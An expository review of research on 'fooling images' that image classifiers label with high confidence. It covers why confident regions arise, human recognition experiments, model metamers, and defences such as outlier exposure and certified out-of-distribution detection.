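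A discriminative model can therefore give a definite answer about an image that would practically never occur. Suppose the joint probability of a piece of static and the label "lion" is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, and that of the same static and each of 999 other labels is 10⁻⁴¹⁰. All these probabilities are negligible, but "lion" is ten billion times as probable as any other label, so its share of the total is about 99.99999%. That share would be correct if one of the 1,000 labels had to apply, and the absurd result comes from assuming that one must.

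Nguyen and colleagues describe the classifier as dividing the space of possible images into regions, one for each category. A category's training photographs occupy a small part of this space, but the classifier assigns the category a much larger region, most of which contains no photographs. A perturbed image lies just across a boundary from a real photograph, while a fooling image can lie deep inside a region, far from every boundary and every photograph, and so get a high confidence. Training corrects the network only where there are training photographs, so it does not lower the confidence in the empty parts.

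Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured how large these regions are in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. They took a training image of one category and picked a number of random directions, each a pattern of static. They then used gradient steps to look for an image that the network assigned to another category with at least 50% confidence, changing the original only by adding these patterns at any strength. The search can reach every image with all 3,072 directions, but it usually fails with one or two. The fewer directions it needs to succeed, the larger the region. In a room, a random line will generally miss another line but meet a plane. Similarly, a search with few directions hits only a region that extends in nearly all of the 3,072 dimensions.

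For every category, fewer than 72 directions were enough, so Fort and colleagues estimated the effective dimension of each region at above 3,000 out of 3,072. This confirms one part of the map, that the regions extend in almost every direction. But the measurement includes any input classified with more than 50% confidence, even recognizable ones, so it doesn't show how much of a region consists of fooling images classified with 99% confidence.

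The regions also grew as the training set increased from 250 images to the full 50,000, and they were larger in wider networks. More accurate networks, and those less sensitive to noise and blur, generally had larger regions. Nguyen and colleagues had suggested that networks are easy to fool because they overfit, and that more data might help. This could still be true, because a region can grow by taking in more real variation. But the measurements give no reason to expect confident regions to shrink around the photographs as networks improve.

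Averaging several networks was the exception, since it improved accuracy and also made the regions smaller. For small groups, the required number of directions rose roughly in proportion to the number of networks. If one network requires 50 directions, three would require about 150, which is still few compared with 3,072. This fits the earlier experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues found images that fooled three networks at once, though for fewer labels.

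The discriminative explanation is incomplete, because an RBF classifier is also discriminative and made no errors on the noise that Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on. Training that ignores p(image) does not constrain confidence in empty regions, and the near-linear components of ordinary networks are one reason it is high there. A generative model isn't necessarily safe. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one that mislabeled 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of perturbed ones. They did not test it on fooling images, which later researchers have tried to defend against using p(image).

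### Fragments that suffice

Many CPPN images share features with the category they score for. One labeled "remote control", for example, has a grid of buttons. This contradicts explanations based on empty regions, which suggest that a fooling image has nothing to do with its category. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a search only has to produce the features that set a category apart, and can omit everything else typical of it. After an experiment in which they erased buttons and other repeated motifs, they concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects.

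The same weakness appears in real photographs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of a photograph that keeps a classifier confident. On CIFAR-10, their procedure repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose loss reduced the confidence least, stopping when blanking out another would have pushed the confidence below 99%. On average, less than 5% of the pixels remained, or about 50 out of 1,024, in their original colors and places.

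Carter and colleagues also ran the classifiers on a selected 5% of the pixels in each test image. One of their networks, ResNet18, labeled 94.8% of these fragments correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the fragments. With a random 5% of the pixels, the network did no better than guessing. Four people shown the selected fragments named the right category 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown full images. Colors such as the blue of the sky probably helped them somewhat.

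Such a fragment is almost a fooling image, since people can seldom name it and the classifier is nearly certain of its label. But the label comes from a real object in the original photograph.

On ImageNet, the classifier Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky. Such pixels are informative because pandas in ImageNet often sit among bamboo, but they would mislead the network in a photograph of bamboo without a panda.

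Carter and colleagues tested whether the fragments contain real information about the categories or the networks are just overconfident. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training image. These networks were almost as accurate on the selected 5% of the test images as ordinary networks are on full images, whereas networks trained on random fragments got only about half right. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments are valid statistical signals in the collection. However, the selection may exaggerate the result. The first network selected different pixels for each image to preserve its own classification, and the arrangement of those pixels may reveal that classification. A new network could then score well by learning the first network's selection patterns.

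The fragments differ from network to network. Carter and colleagues tested a second ResNet18, identical except for its random starting numbers, on the fragments chosen for the first, and it labeled only 25.8% correctly. Two networks of other designs did about as badly. Many different sets of pixels are therefore enough to tell the categories apart, and each network comes to depend on its own set. This would also explain why an image that exploits the features one network depends on often fails to fool another.

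### Is the search partly to blame?

These explanations all concern the classifier, but the search also determines which high-scoring images people see. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains why unconstrained searches rarely produce anything like a photograph. Natural images consist mostly of gradual changes over large areas, but networks also respond strongly to fine patterns that people hardly notice. A search that adjusts pixels independently raises the score by adding those patterns.

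Direct Ascent Synthesis, Fort and Whitaker's method, changes this balance by adjusting coarse and fine layers together. The gradient for the single cell of the 1 × 1 layer is the sum of the gradients of all 50,176 pixels beneath it. If every pixel's gradient is g, the sum is 50,176g. If the gradients have size g but random signs, most of them cancel, and the sum typically has a size of only 224g. A coarse layer thus amplifies changes that many pixels share, so the search builds up broad shapes before fine grain can dominate. The resulting pictures are recognizable, and Fort and Whitaker conclude from them that discriminative models contain generative abilities that traditional searches fail to bring out.

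D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, obtained better pictures from CLIP, again without retraining it. They represented each picture with a small network, as the CPPN encoding does, but adjusted the network by gradient steps instead of evolution, settling coarse features before fine ones. Their pictures scored 72.5 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of pictures departs statistically from real photographs, so lower is better. Direct Ascent Synthesis scored 161.8 with one CLIP model and 121.6 with three, while GLIDE, an image generator trained for the purpose, scored 12.2. CLIP did not supply all of the realism, because the search also had considerable help from existing photographs. It started from a blurred version of a photograph with a similar caption, and a further term kept the picture close to other natural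 photographs.

D'Orazio and colleagues also compare their method with one that adjusts pixels directly and produces visible artifacts. That method scored 61.4 on CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches its text, compared with 38.6 for theirs. The more natural pictures did not score highest, so a search for the highest score alone would not necessarily favor them.

A better search doesn't explain why the unrecognizable pictures score so well. CLIP also differs from the classifiers in most fooling experiments in that it learned to match pictures with captions instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so it may have had to learn more about how whole scenes look.

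Several experiments ran the same kind of search on networks that had been trained differently. Adversarial training uses perturbed images with their correct labels, so that small changes no longer switch the network's answer. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) reports that ordinary gradient ascent on such a classifier's scores produces images that resemble the chosen category. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), a search changed photographs by the same large amount for three networks. The results resembled the target category for an adversarially trained network and for one made robust by averaging over added noise, but not for an ordinary network. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports the same contrast for CLIP. When a search altered a noisy gray picture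 to match a text, robust versions of CLIP produced meaningful images and ordinary versions produced noise.

Training therefore affects whether a simple search ends at a recognizable picture, so the search is not the only cause of unrecognizable results. Robust networks may still have fooling images, since these results show only that gradient ascent tends to find other images first. When Carter and colleagues applied their procedure to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it was also at least 99% confident about small fragments that look meaningless to people.

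## Can people really not tell what the images show?

Nguyen and colleagues judged their images unrecognizable without testing the claim on viewers. An experimenter testing it could ask people to name what they see, to choose from a list of labels, or to decide whether the picture shows any of the listed things. Someone who cannot name a picture may still choose its label from a list more often than chance, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from this difference.

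### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight online experiments with 1,800 participants. Five used fooling images, and the other three used perturbed digits, photographs with a small patch of noise, and altered 3D objects. In most of the eight, participants were told about a machine that labels pictures, sometimes in surprising ways. They then saw pictures that had been given surprising labels and had to guess the machine's label. Zhou and Firestone describe this as asking people to "think like a machine".

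The first experiment used 48 of the CPPN images that fooled AlexNet. Each appeared with two labels, the one AlexNet had given it and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. Participants chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and they preferred it for 45 of the 48 images.

A participant could do this on color alone, since a round golden blob matches "bagel" better than "pinwheel" whether or not it looks much like a bagel. The second experiment therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Participants still tended to prefer AlexNet's first choice for 71% of the images.

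In the third experiment, all 48 labels appeared at once, and 88% of participants chose AlexNet's label more often than chance. Another group saw the same pictures and labels, but their instructions only asked "What is this?" and did not mention a machine. The figure for that group was 90%, so the result does not depend on people imagining how a machine might answer.

Zhou and Firestone also tested eight of the static images made with direct encoding. Participants saw all eight together, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the static image that matched best. 81% of participants beat chance, and people picked each image for its own label more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing. A close look reveals a small shape in each image, often near the center. Participants also did better on later trials, so practice may help.

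### How much agreement is that?

A figure such as 88% gives the share of people who agreed with the classifier, but not how many pictures each of them matched. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reexamined the data to find out. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who answers at random will match the classifier once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted people as agreeing with the classifier if they matched it at least twice, and also counted half of those who matched it exactly once, so a participant with two matches counted as much as one with 48.

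To show what this way of counting can produce, Dujmović and colleagues calculated the score of blindfolded participants. Each blind guess is right with probability 1/48, so the probability of exactly k matches in 48 trials is

P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 48. The formula gives 36.4% for no matches and 37.2% for exactly one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the 37.2% to the 26.4% gives 45%. By this count, nearly half of a group that never saw the pictures would agree with the machine.

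The real participants did far better than 45%, so they were getting some information from the pictures. The count is a reasonable test of whether people agree with the classifier at all, but a poor measure of how much they agree. To measure that, Dujmović and colleagues used the average share of pictures on which a participant chose the classifier's label.

| Test | Chance | Participants above chance | Average agreement |
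|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 74.2% |
| AlexNet's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 61.6% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2.1% | 88% | 10.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 90% | 10.0% |
| Eight static images for each label | 12.5% | 81% | 29.0% |

Ten percent of 48 pictures is a little under five. None of the 335 participants in the two tests with 48 labels matched the classifier on as many as half of the pictures.

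The matches were also concentrated on a few pictures. One shows a chain-link fence, and most people chose that label. Others had a feature that fits several labels, including AlexNet's, such as the rows of rectangles in the "computer keyboard". For 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance. Zhou and Firestone had found above-chance agreement for 79% of the pictures in the same test, probably because they counted any excess over 1 in 48. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked the labels for each picture by how many people chose them, AlexNet's label came ninth or tenth on average. Another label was more popular than AlexNet's for at least three-quarters of the pictures.

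A simple model shows how the same people could score 74% with two labels and 10% with 48. Suppose everyone recognizes three of the 48 pictures outright. For the other 45, a participant rules out each wrong label with a probability of 45%, because its color or shape doesn't fit, and then guesses among the labels that are left. If r is the probability that a wrong label survives, here 0.55, the chance of choosing correctly among n labels is

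[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ] / (n × r)

With the three recognized pictures added, the model gives 74% for two labels and 10% for 48 labels. Its two adjustable numbers were set using those two results, so matching them does not test the model. But it also predicts 47% for a choice among four random labels, and Dujmović and colleagues measured 49.8% when they tested this with ten of the same pictures. The data are roughly what one would expect if people recognized a few pictures and used elimination on the rest.

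### Changing the labels and the pictures

If participants work by elimination, they should do worse when the wrong labels fit the picture as well as the right one. Dujmović and colleagues tested this in the first of five new experiments, each with about 200 people. One of the ten pictures contains a glowing orange curve, which the classifier labels "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. Half of the participants chose between "volcano" and three labels that also suggest an orange curve: "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The other half saw the right label with three random ones. Participants agreed with the classifier 28.5% of the time when given the competing labels and 49.8% of the time when given the random ones, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

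The experimenters chose the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% is closer to a lower limit than to a typical value. But all three rival labels are also among the classifier's 1,000 categories, and it still gave "volcano" more than 99% confidence. Zhou and Firestone had used AlexNet's second choice as the rival label, which may have been an easier test than it seems. When the first choice has over 99%, the second has less than 1%, and it isn't necessarily the label that people find most tempting.

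The second experiment varied the pictures. Nguyen and colleagues had produced five for each label, and a separate group of 100 people picked the one most like the named object and the one least like it. Other participants chose the classifier's label far more often than chance for the best pictures, but avoided it for the worst, choosing it less often than chance. The classifier was equally confident about both sets. A result from one "penguin" picture therefore can't be extended to others that the same method produced for that label.

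People had more trouble picking the classifier's label for pictures made to fool a digit classifier. In the third experiment, participants chose among ten labels for all four types of image that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. They matched the classifier about 26% of the time on the ImageNet pictures, compared with 10% for guessing. On the MNIST pictures, they were slightly above chance with the CPPN encoding and at chance with direct encoding. The MNIST pictures are gray, so people could not use color to rule out labels.

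Static that ImageNet classifiers label with confidence can also be meaningless to people. In their fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and used gradient steps until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave the chosen label more than 99%. Participants saw three of these pictures beside photographs of the named object and picked the one that matched. They did no better than guessing, and no picture scored significantly above chance. People did find a match in Zhou and Firestone's earlier static test, but that static came from an evolutionary search, and some of it had a faint central shape. Gradient steps can spread the effect over every pixel, so the resulting picture need not contain anything people can recognize.

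The fifth experiment tested images that fool many classifiers at once. If people and networks use some of the same features, an image that fools many networks should be easier for people to recognize. Zhou and Firestone had similarly conjectured that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target whenever an attack is visible, transfers well and fools a system that recognizes ordinary objects as accurately as people do. Dujmović and colleagues searched 10,000 evolved images for ones that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way, and chose 20 with a median confidence of 92.6%. The networks included AlexNet, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet v2.

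People chose the networks' label well above the 25% chance level when the alternatives were random, but below chance when the alternatives were competing labels. With competing alternatives, two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time. Two people agreed more often than a person and a network did.

This counts against the conjecture, but less than the numbers alone would, because one of the researchers had first removed any picture that simply looked like its label, and those pictures would have supported Zhou and Firestone. The experiment does show that some images fool nearly every network in a varied group without becoming recognizable to people, which the transfer tests of Nguyen and colleagues had left open.

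### Looking like a bagel and looking to be a bagel

Zhou and Firestone do not think their participants recognized the pictures in the ordinary sense. They doubt that people could identify the labels without some idea of the options. To explain the agreement, they distinguish between looking like a thing and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, and a snakeskin shoe has features of a snake, but no one mistakes either for the animal. Similarly, the golden blob looks more like a bagel than a baseball, but it does not look to be a bagel.

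A standard classifier's output can't show that an image fits none of the labels, because softmax only compares the labels with each other. Similarly, a participant who has to choose one of 48 labels can't answer that none of them fits. This explains how people can find a picture meaningless and still prefer the classifier's label to a random one.

People's agreement with the classifier does not explain its confidence. A person who thinks a blob looks a little like a bagel will usually think it also looks a little like a pretzel, while the classifier puts almost all its confidence on one label. Zhou and Firestone suggest that applying a softmax to the whole group's choices could also turn a mild human preference into high confidence. But the result depends on the scale of the raw scores. In the static test, an average of 29% of choices went to the matching image, leaving about 10% for each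 of the other seven. With these shares as raw scores, softmax gives the matching image only 15%. It gives nearly 100% if the raw scores are instead the vote counts from the 167 participants, because the matching image leads by about 31 votes. The calculation can produce almost any confidence, so it can't show that people and classifiers are similarly sure.

The distinction also does not cover pictures in which people see no resemblance at all. Zhou and Firestone argue that people may miss some patterns because of the limits of their eyes, rather than because they categorize objects differently. That may well be true of the finest static. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that it is the main reason, since the same algorithm produced both pictures that people could match to their labels and pictures that they could not. It also would not explain the volcano picture, in which people see the orange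 curve clearly but do not take it as proof of a volcano.

### Images that match a photograph inside the network

A search for fooling images maximizes one of a network's outputs, which may drive the network into internal states that no photograph would produce. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* by using model metamers, which are images made to produce the same internal activity in a network as a given photograph. The name comes from color science, where metamers are lights of different physical composition that look identical to people.

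The procedure resembles gradient ascent on a label, with a different target:

1. Run the network on a photograph and record the activity, a, at one chosen stage.
2. Create an image of random noise.
3. Run the network on this image and record its activity, a′, at the same stage.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that most reduces the mismatch ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖, leaving the network as it is.
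5. Repeat the last two steps until the mismatch is very small.

Each later stage of these networks uses only the output of earlier stages. A metamer that matches a photograph's activity at one stage therefore matches it at every later stage, including the final scores, and the network gives both images almost the same confidence. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activity matched the photograph's much more closely than the activity of two randomly paired photographs would match, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label. A metamer is a fooling image when the network gives the photograph high confidence and people can't recognize the metamer.

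Feather and colleagues showed each picture to about 20 people, then showed them a burst of visual noise. The participants then clicked on one of 16 icons to say what kind of object they had seen, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers made from early stages closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognized them. Recognition was worse for metamers from later stages, and for the latest stages it was close to chance in all ten standard networks, five of which were trained on larger image collections than the usual ImageNet set. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and the participants' mistakes followed no detectable pattern.

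Networks trained without category labels gave similar results, so the labels are not the cause. Two speech-recognition networks also gave similar results, producing metamers that sounded like noise to listeners. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize, though still harder than photographs. A penalty that favored smooth pictures also helped, but less than adversarial training.

Feather and colleagues found that other networks, like people, generally failed to recognize the late-stage metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across all the vision models, the metamers that were hard for people to recognize were also hard for other networks. Much of the mismatch is therefore specific to each network, and people fail on these images for much the same reason that a second network does.

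The images that are least readable to people tend to depend most on a single network, which makes them the least likely to fool another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use them against an unknown classifier. There are exceptions, such as the 20 images that fooled at least nine of ten networks, but Dujmović and colleagues had to select them from thousands.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made metamers for several networks at once, adjusting the picture for each network in turn. If the unreadable part of a metamer is peculiar to one network, matching several should remove it. With four convolutional networks, even late-stage metamers became recognizable. With four transformers, including ViT-B, the metamers were neither recognizable nor natural-looking. The study measured recognizability with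 other networks and automatic measures of image quality, and did not test whether people would agree. The result suggests that making an image work on more convolutional networks tends to make it look more like the object.

People may have peculiarities of their own that no one else shares. To find them in the same way, researchers would need to read out the activity of a person's visual system in detail, which they cannot do. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) instead started from a picture and changed it along directions taken from a network's features, using each answer to choose the size of the next change, until people could no longer reliably tell the altered picture from the original. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early features than to those based on its late ones. In the metamer tests, trouble appeared at the late stages, but Feather and colleagues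 asked people what a picture shows, whereas Kamao and colleagues asked whether two pictures look the same. Both results can hold because a person can see that two patches of static differ without being able to name either.

### Newer classifiers

Zhou and Firestone, and Dujmović and colleagues, both worked mostly with AlexNet and other networks from before 2020. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. They took two classifiers at a time, assigned each a different label, such as "lion" and "garbage truck", and searched for a picture that each classifier gave its assigned label. The search adjusted the input of an image generator, so the pictures contain object-like forms. Sixty participants chose between the two labels for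 a total of 1,008 pictures.

People chose between the labels of two classifiers on pictures made so that the two would disagree. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The four classifiers had to average 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two labels. However, none of them did much better than the others, as a classifier that labeled the pictures as people do would have.

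Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures, so nothing forced their average agreement with people to be 50%. On average, these classifiers matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that were larger or more resistant to small perturbations did not match people noticeably better. Newer and more robust classifiers therefore still place the boundaries between categories differently than people do.

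People mostly agreed on what they saw in these images, so they are not fooling images. Reznik and colleagues used the generator partly to avoid fooling images, which had appeared in *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019). That earlier team adjusted pixels directly, using classifiers of digits and small color photographs. When both classifiers in a pair were adversarially trained, people often could not recognize the resulting pictures, so adversarial training does not rid a classifier of fooling images.

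### Naming, choosing and rejecting

Free naming is the task closest to what Nguyen and colleagues meant by "unrecognizable", and it has been tested the least. Dujmović and colleagues asked 20 people to suggest three labels for each image that fooled many networks, and used the answers to help choose the competing labels for their main experiment. Participants in that experiment chose the networks' label less often than chance. People therefore see something in these images, but it tends not to be what the classifiers report. This fits Zhou and Firestone's view that people would seldom arrive at the label unaided. The evidence is indirect, however, because Dujmović and colleagues do not report how often anyone suggested the classifier's label.

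Neither team let participants answer that a picture showed none of the options. Golan and colleagues came closer to allowing this. They showed 30 people 720 pictures on which digit classifiers disagreed, mixed with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. For each picture, participants rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, from 0 to 100%. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so a person could give every digit zero. The classifiers also had a separate output for each digit instead of softmax. Pairs of ordinary classifiers still detected different digits, such as a 3 and a 7, in pictures that looked meaningless to people. A generative model best predicted the ratings.

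Borji gave people a "cannot tell" button in the pilot with color photographs that were altered without changing the classifier's label. The five participants named 85% of the unaltered pictures correctly, which is low because the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. As the alterations grew, participants pressed the button more often instead of guessing among the ten categories. They pressed it on 11% of trials at a moderate alteration, 37% at a larger one and 83% at the largest. The last figure rests on only 12 judgments, in which people pressed the button ten times and named the original object once. The pilot shows that people often decline to answer when they are allowed to, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a guess. Random noise of the same strength made the pictures about as hard to name, so the pilot does not show that these alterations are especially confusing to people.

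Whether people can tell what a fooling image shows therefore depends on the task. If they are asked to name the image, they will probably not give the classifier's label unless the image is one of the few that resemble the object. When they choose from a short list of unrelated labels, they pick the classifier's label well above chance for many CPPN images. Their choices are close to chance when the other labels fit equally well, and also for static made by gradient steps. If they are allowed to reject the image, they mostly seem to do so, but the direct evidence is limited and comes from digits and altered photographs, not from the ImageNet images of Nguyen and colleagues.

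A CAPTCHA that asks for every picture of a lion lets people reject any picture by leaving it unselected, which favors the designer. But the instruction also supplies the label, which can make a faint resemblance visible. A designer can't assume that people will reject a picture just because a classifier labels it with high confidence and it came from a method known for unrecognizable results. In the experiments by Dujmović and colleagues, the classifier was equally confident about the pictures that people found easiest and hardest to match to its labels, and the researchers could tell them apart only by asking people.

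## Can a classifier be taught to reject them?

An obvious remedy is to put fooling images into the training set under a label of their own. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with CPPN images:

1. Train a network on the usual n labels.
2. Evolve images that this network labels with high confidence.
3. Add them to the training set under an extra label, n + 1.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged set.
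5. Evolve images against the new network, add these to the extra label as well, and repeat.

Half of the added images came from the first generation of a search and half from the last, so the extra label covered both simple and highly evolved patterns.

The researchers trained 15 networks on MNIST, the first on digits alone. The second network's training set also included 6,000 fooling images under an extra label, about as many as there are examples of each digit, and every later network got 1,000 more. By the last network, fooling images made up almost a quarter of the training set. The evolutionary algorithm still found new fooling images for every network. Median confidence in these images fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it was above 97% for all the others and 99.15% for the last. The networks misread between 0.83% and 1.01% of real digits throughout,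 so retraining did not harm their accuracy on those digits.

One round of retraining had a much larger effect on ImageNet than on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images under an extra label, about seven times the number of photographs in a typical category. The classifier's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Without this larger share of fooling images, retraining did not stop the fooling. On MNIST, increasing their share did not help.

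To find out what the retrained ImageNet network had learned, Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognizable CPPN pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder. The network had never seen these pictures, but it gave 45 of them (64%) the extra label. It had therefore learned to recognize the style of CPPN pictures in general. They suspect that this style is easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which would explain why retraining failed on MNIST.

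In the Picbreeder check, the retrained network rejected most of the pictures for their style, even though the original network had often labeled such pictures sensibly. The experiment also provides little evidence about other generators, because Nguyen and colleagues attacked the retrained networks only with CPPN images, and static and gradient-ascent images don't share the CPPN style.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the retraining on three ImageNet networks, using three kinds of search. The table shows median confidence before and after.

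| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN encoding, original settings | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct encoding, longer search | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
| One pixel at a time | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

After retraining, only ResNet-50 became hard to fool, and only with static from direct encoding. The one-pixel search could still fool retrained networks, but it used 150,000 classifier runs per label, three times as many as before, so its results don't show that fooling became easier. The drop for CPPN images on AlexNet was small compared with the fall to 11.7% in the original experiment. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks, while Nguyen and colleagues trained a new one for 450,000 steps with extra weight on the fooling images. Either difference could explain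 the gap, but neither team tested which one does.

### Low confidence on unrelated images

An extra label is not the only way to reject a picture. A classifier could also spread its confidence evenly over the existing labels, and a user could then ignore any answer below a threshold. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to do this on a large collection of unrelated pictures, or outliers. For each pair of a labeled photograph and an outlier, training tries to reduce

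−log p(correct label | photograph) − 0.5 × (1/n) × [log p(label 1 | outlier) + … + log p(label n | outlier)]

The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer. The second is smallest when the classifier assigns every label the same probability for an outlier. With ten labels, equal probabilities give an average penalty of 2.3, while assigning 99.99% to one label and splitting the rest equally among the others gives 10.3, both before multiplying by 0.5.

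For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the training outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images, with the CIFAR pictures removed. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the classifier on kinds of outlier it had not seen in training. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers and measured what share of ordinary photographs it also rejected. Outlier exposure cut this share from 34.9% to 9.5% on average. When the outliers were static in which every value is one of two extremes, the share fell from 47.6% to 0.5%.

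Variety among the outliers mattered. Training with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 categories helped less than using 30, though going beyond 50 added little. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to the training photographs, the classifier memorized that type of noise and became no better at detecting anything else. This resembles the Picbreeder result, where the network learned the style of its negative examples. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that adding a "reject" label worked less well than training the classifier to spread its confidence evenly across the existing labels when shown an outlier.

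These tests use outliers that nobody has optimized, whereas a fooling image comes from a search for high confidence. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) measured the difference with the AUC, which here is the chance that a random ordinary photograph gets higher confidence than a random outlier. Guessing would give 50%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure, the AUC on random static was 98.8%. Meinke and Hein then altered each static picture by a limited amount, using gradient steps to raise the classifier's confidence. The AUC fell to 0%, so the altered static consistently got higher confidence than the real photographs.

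Hein and colleagues had proposed a stricter training method, ACET, which searches near each outlier for the picture the network labels most confidently, then trains the network to be less confident there. In Meinke and Hein's test, the same attack never succeeded against ACET on CIFAR-10 and succeeded for 3.5% of static pictures on CIFAR-100. But such results can be misleading, because ACET makes the confidence almost flat around outliers. The gradient can then be exactly zero, which stops an attack that follows it even if there is a picture nearby that the network labels confidently.

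### Guarantees

A mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on how good the attack is. Meinke and Hein obtained one by combining the classifier with two simple models of p(image), one for ordinary pictures and one for outliers:

confidence in label i = [cᵢ × p(x | ordinary) + (1/n) × p(x | outlier)] / [p(x | ordinary) + p(x | outlier)]

Here cᵢ is the classifier's own softmax share for label i. Each of the two models is a sum of 100 bell curves, and the outlier model's curves are at least twice as wide as the other model's. Far from all the data, the narrower curves fall toward zero much faster, so the outlier terms dominate and every label's share approaches 1/n. This prevents the unlimited growth of confidence that Hein and colleagues had proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

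The formula also limits the classifier's confidence throughout a region around a given picture. Meinke and Hein calculated the largest region around each of 200 static pictures in which no label could get more than 11% on a ten-label task. The bell curves are too crude to help closer to real photographs. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) changed photographs of house numbers by at most 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which lowered the AUC of a CIFAR-10 classifier of this type from 97.1% to 14.8%.

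A training method called GOOD uses interval bounds. It passes a lower and an upper limit for each pixel through the network, instead of a single value. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result can't be lower than 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1 or higher than 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. Repeating this for every unit and layer gives an upper limit on the confidence for all pictures within the pixel limits, and training lowers that limit around outliers. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not a CIFAR-10 category, the method guarantees that the confidence in any label stays below 22.7% as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.01.

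Interval bounds become loose in deep networks, so GOOD requires shallow ones, which label photographs less accurately. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, therefore kept an ordinary deep classifier and added a small detector with guaranteed bounds. If the detector puts the probability that the picture is ordinary at d, the final confidence in label i is

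d × cᵢ + (1 − d)/n

Even if an attacker raises cᵢ to 100%, the result can't exceed d + (1 − d)/n. With ten labels (n = 10) and d guaranteed to be at most 0.2, the limit is 28%.

The table shows how well CIFAR-10 classifiers separated ordinary photographs from house numbers in tests from the paper that introduced ProoD, a combined method. ATOM, like ACET, trains on worst cases near outliers. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.01.

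| Training | Accuracy on photographs | AUC | AUC under attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | none |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | none |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | none |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | none |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

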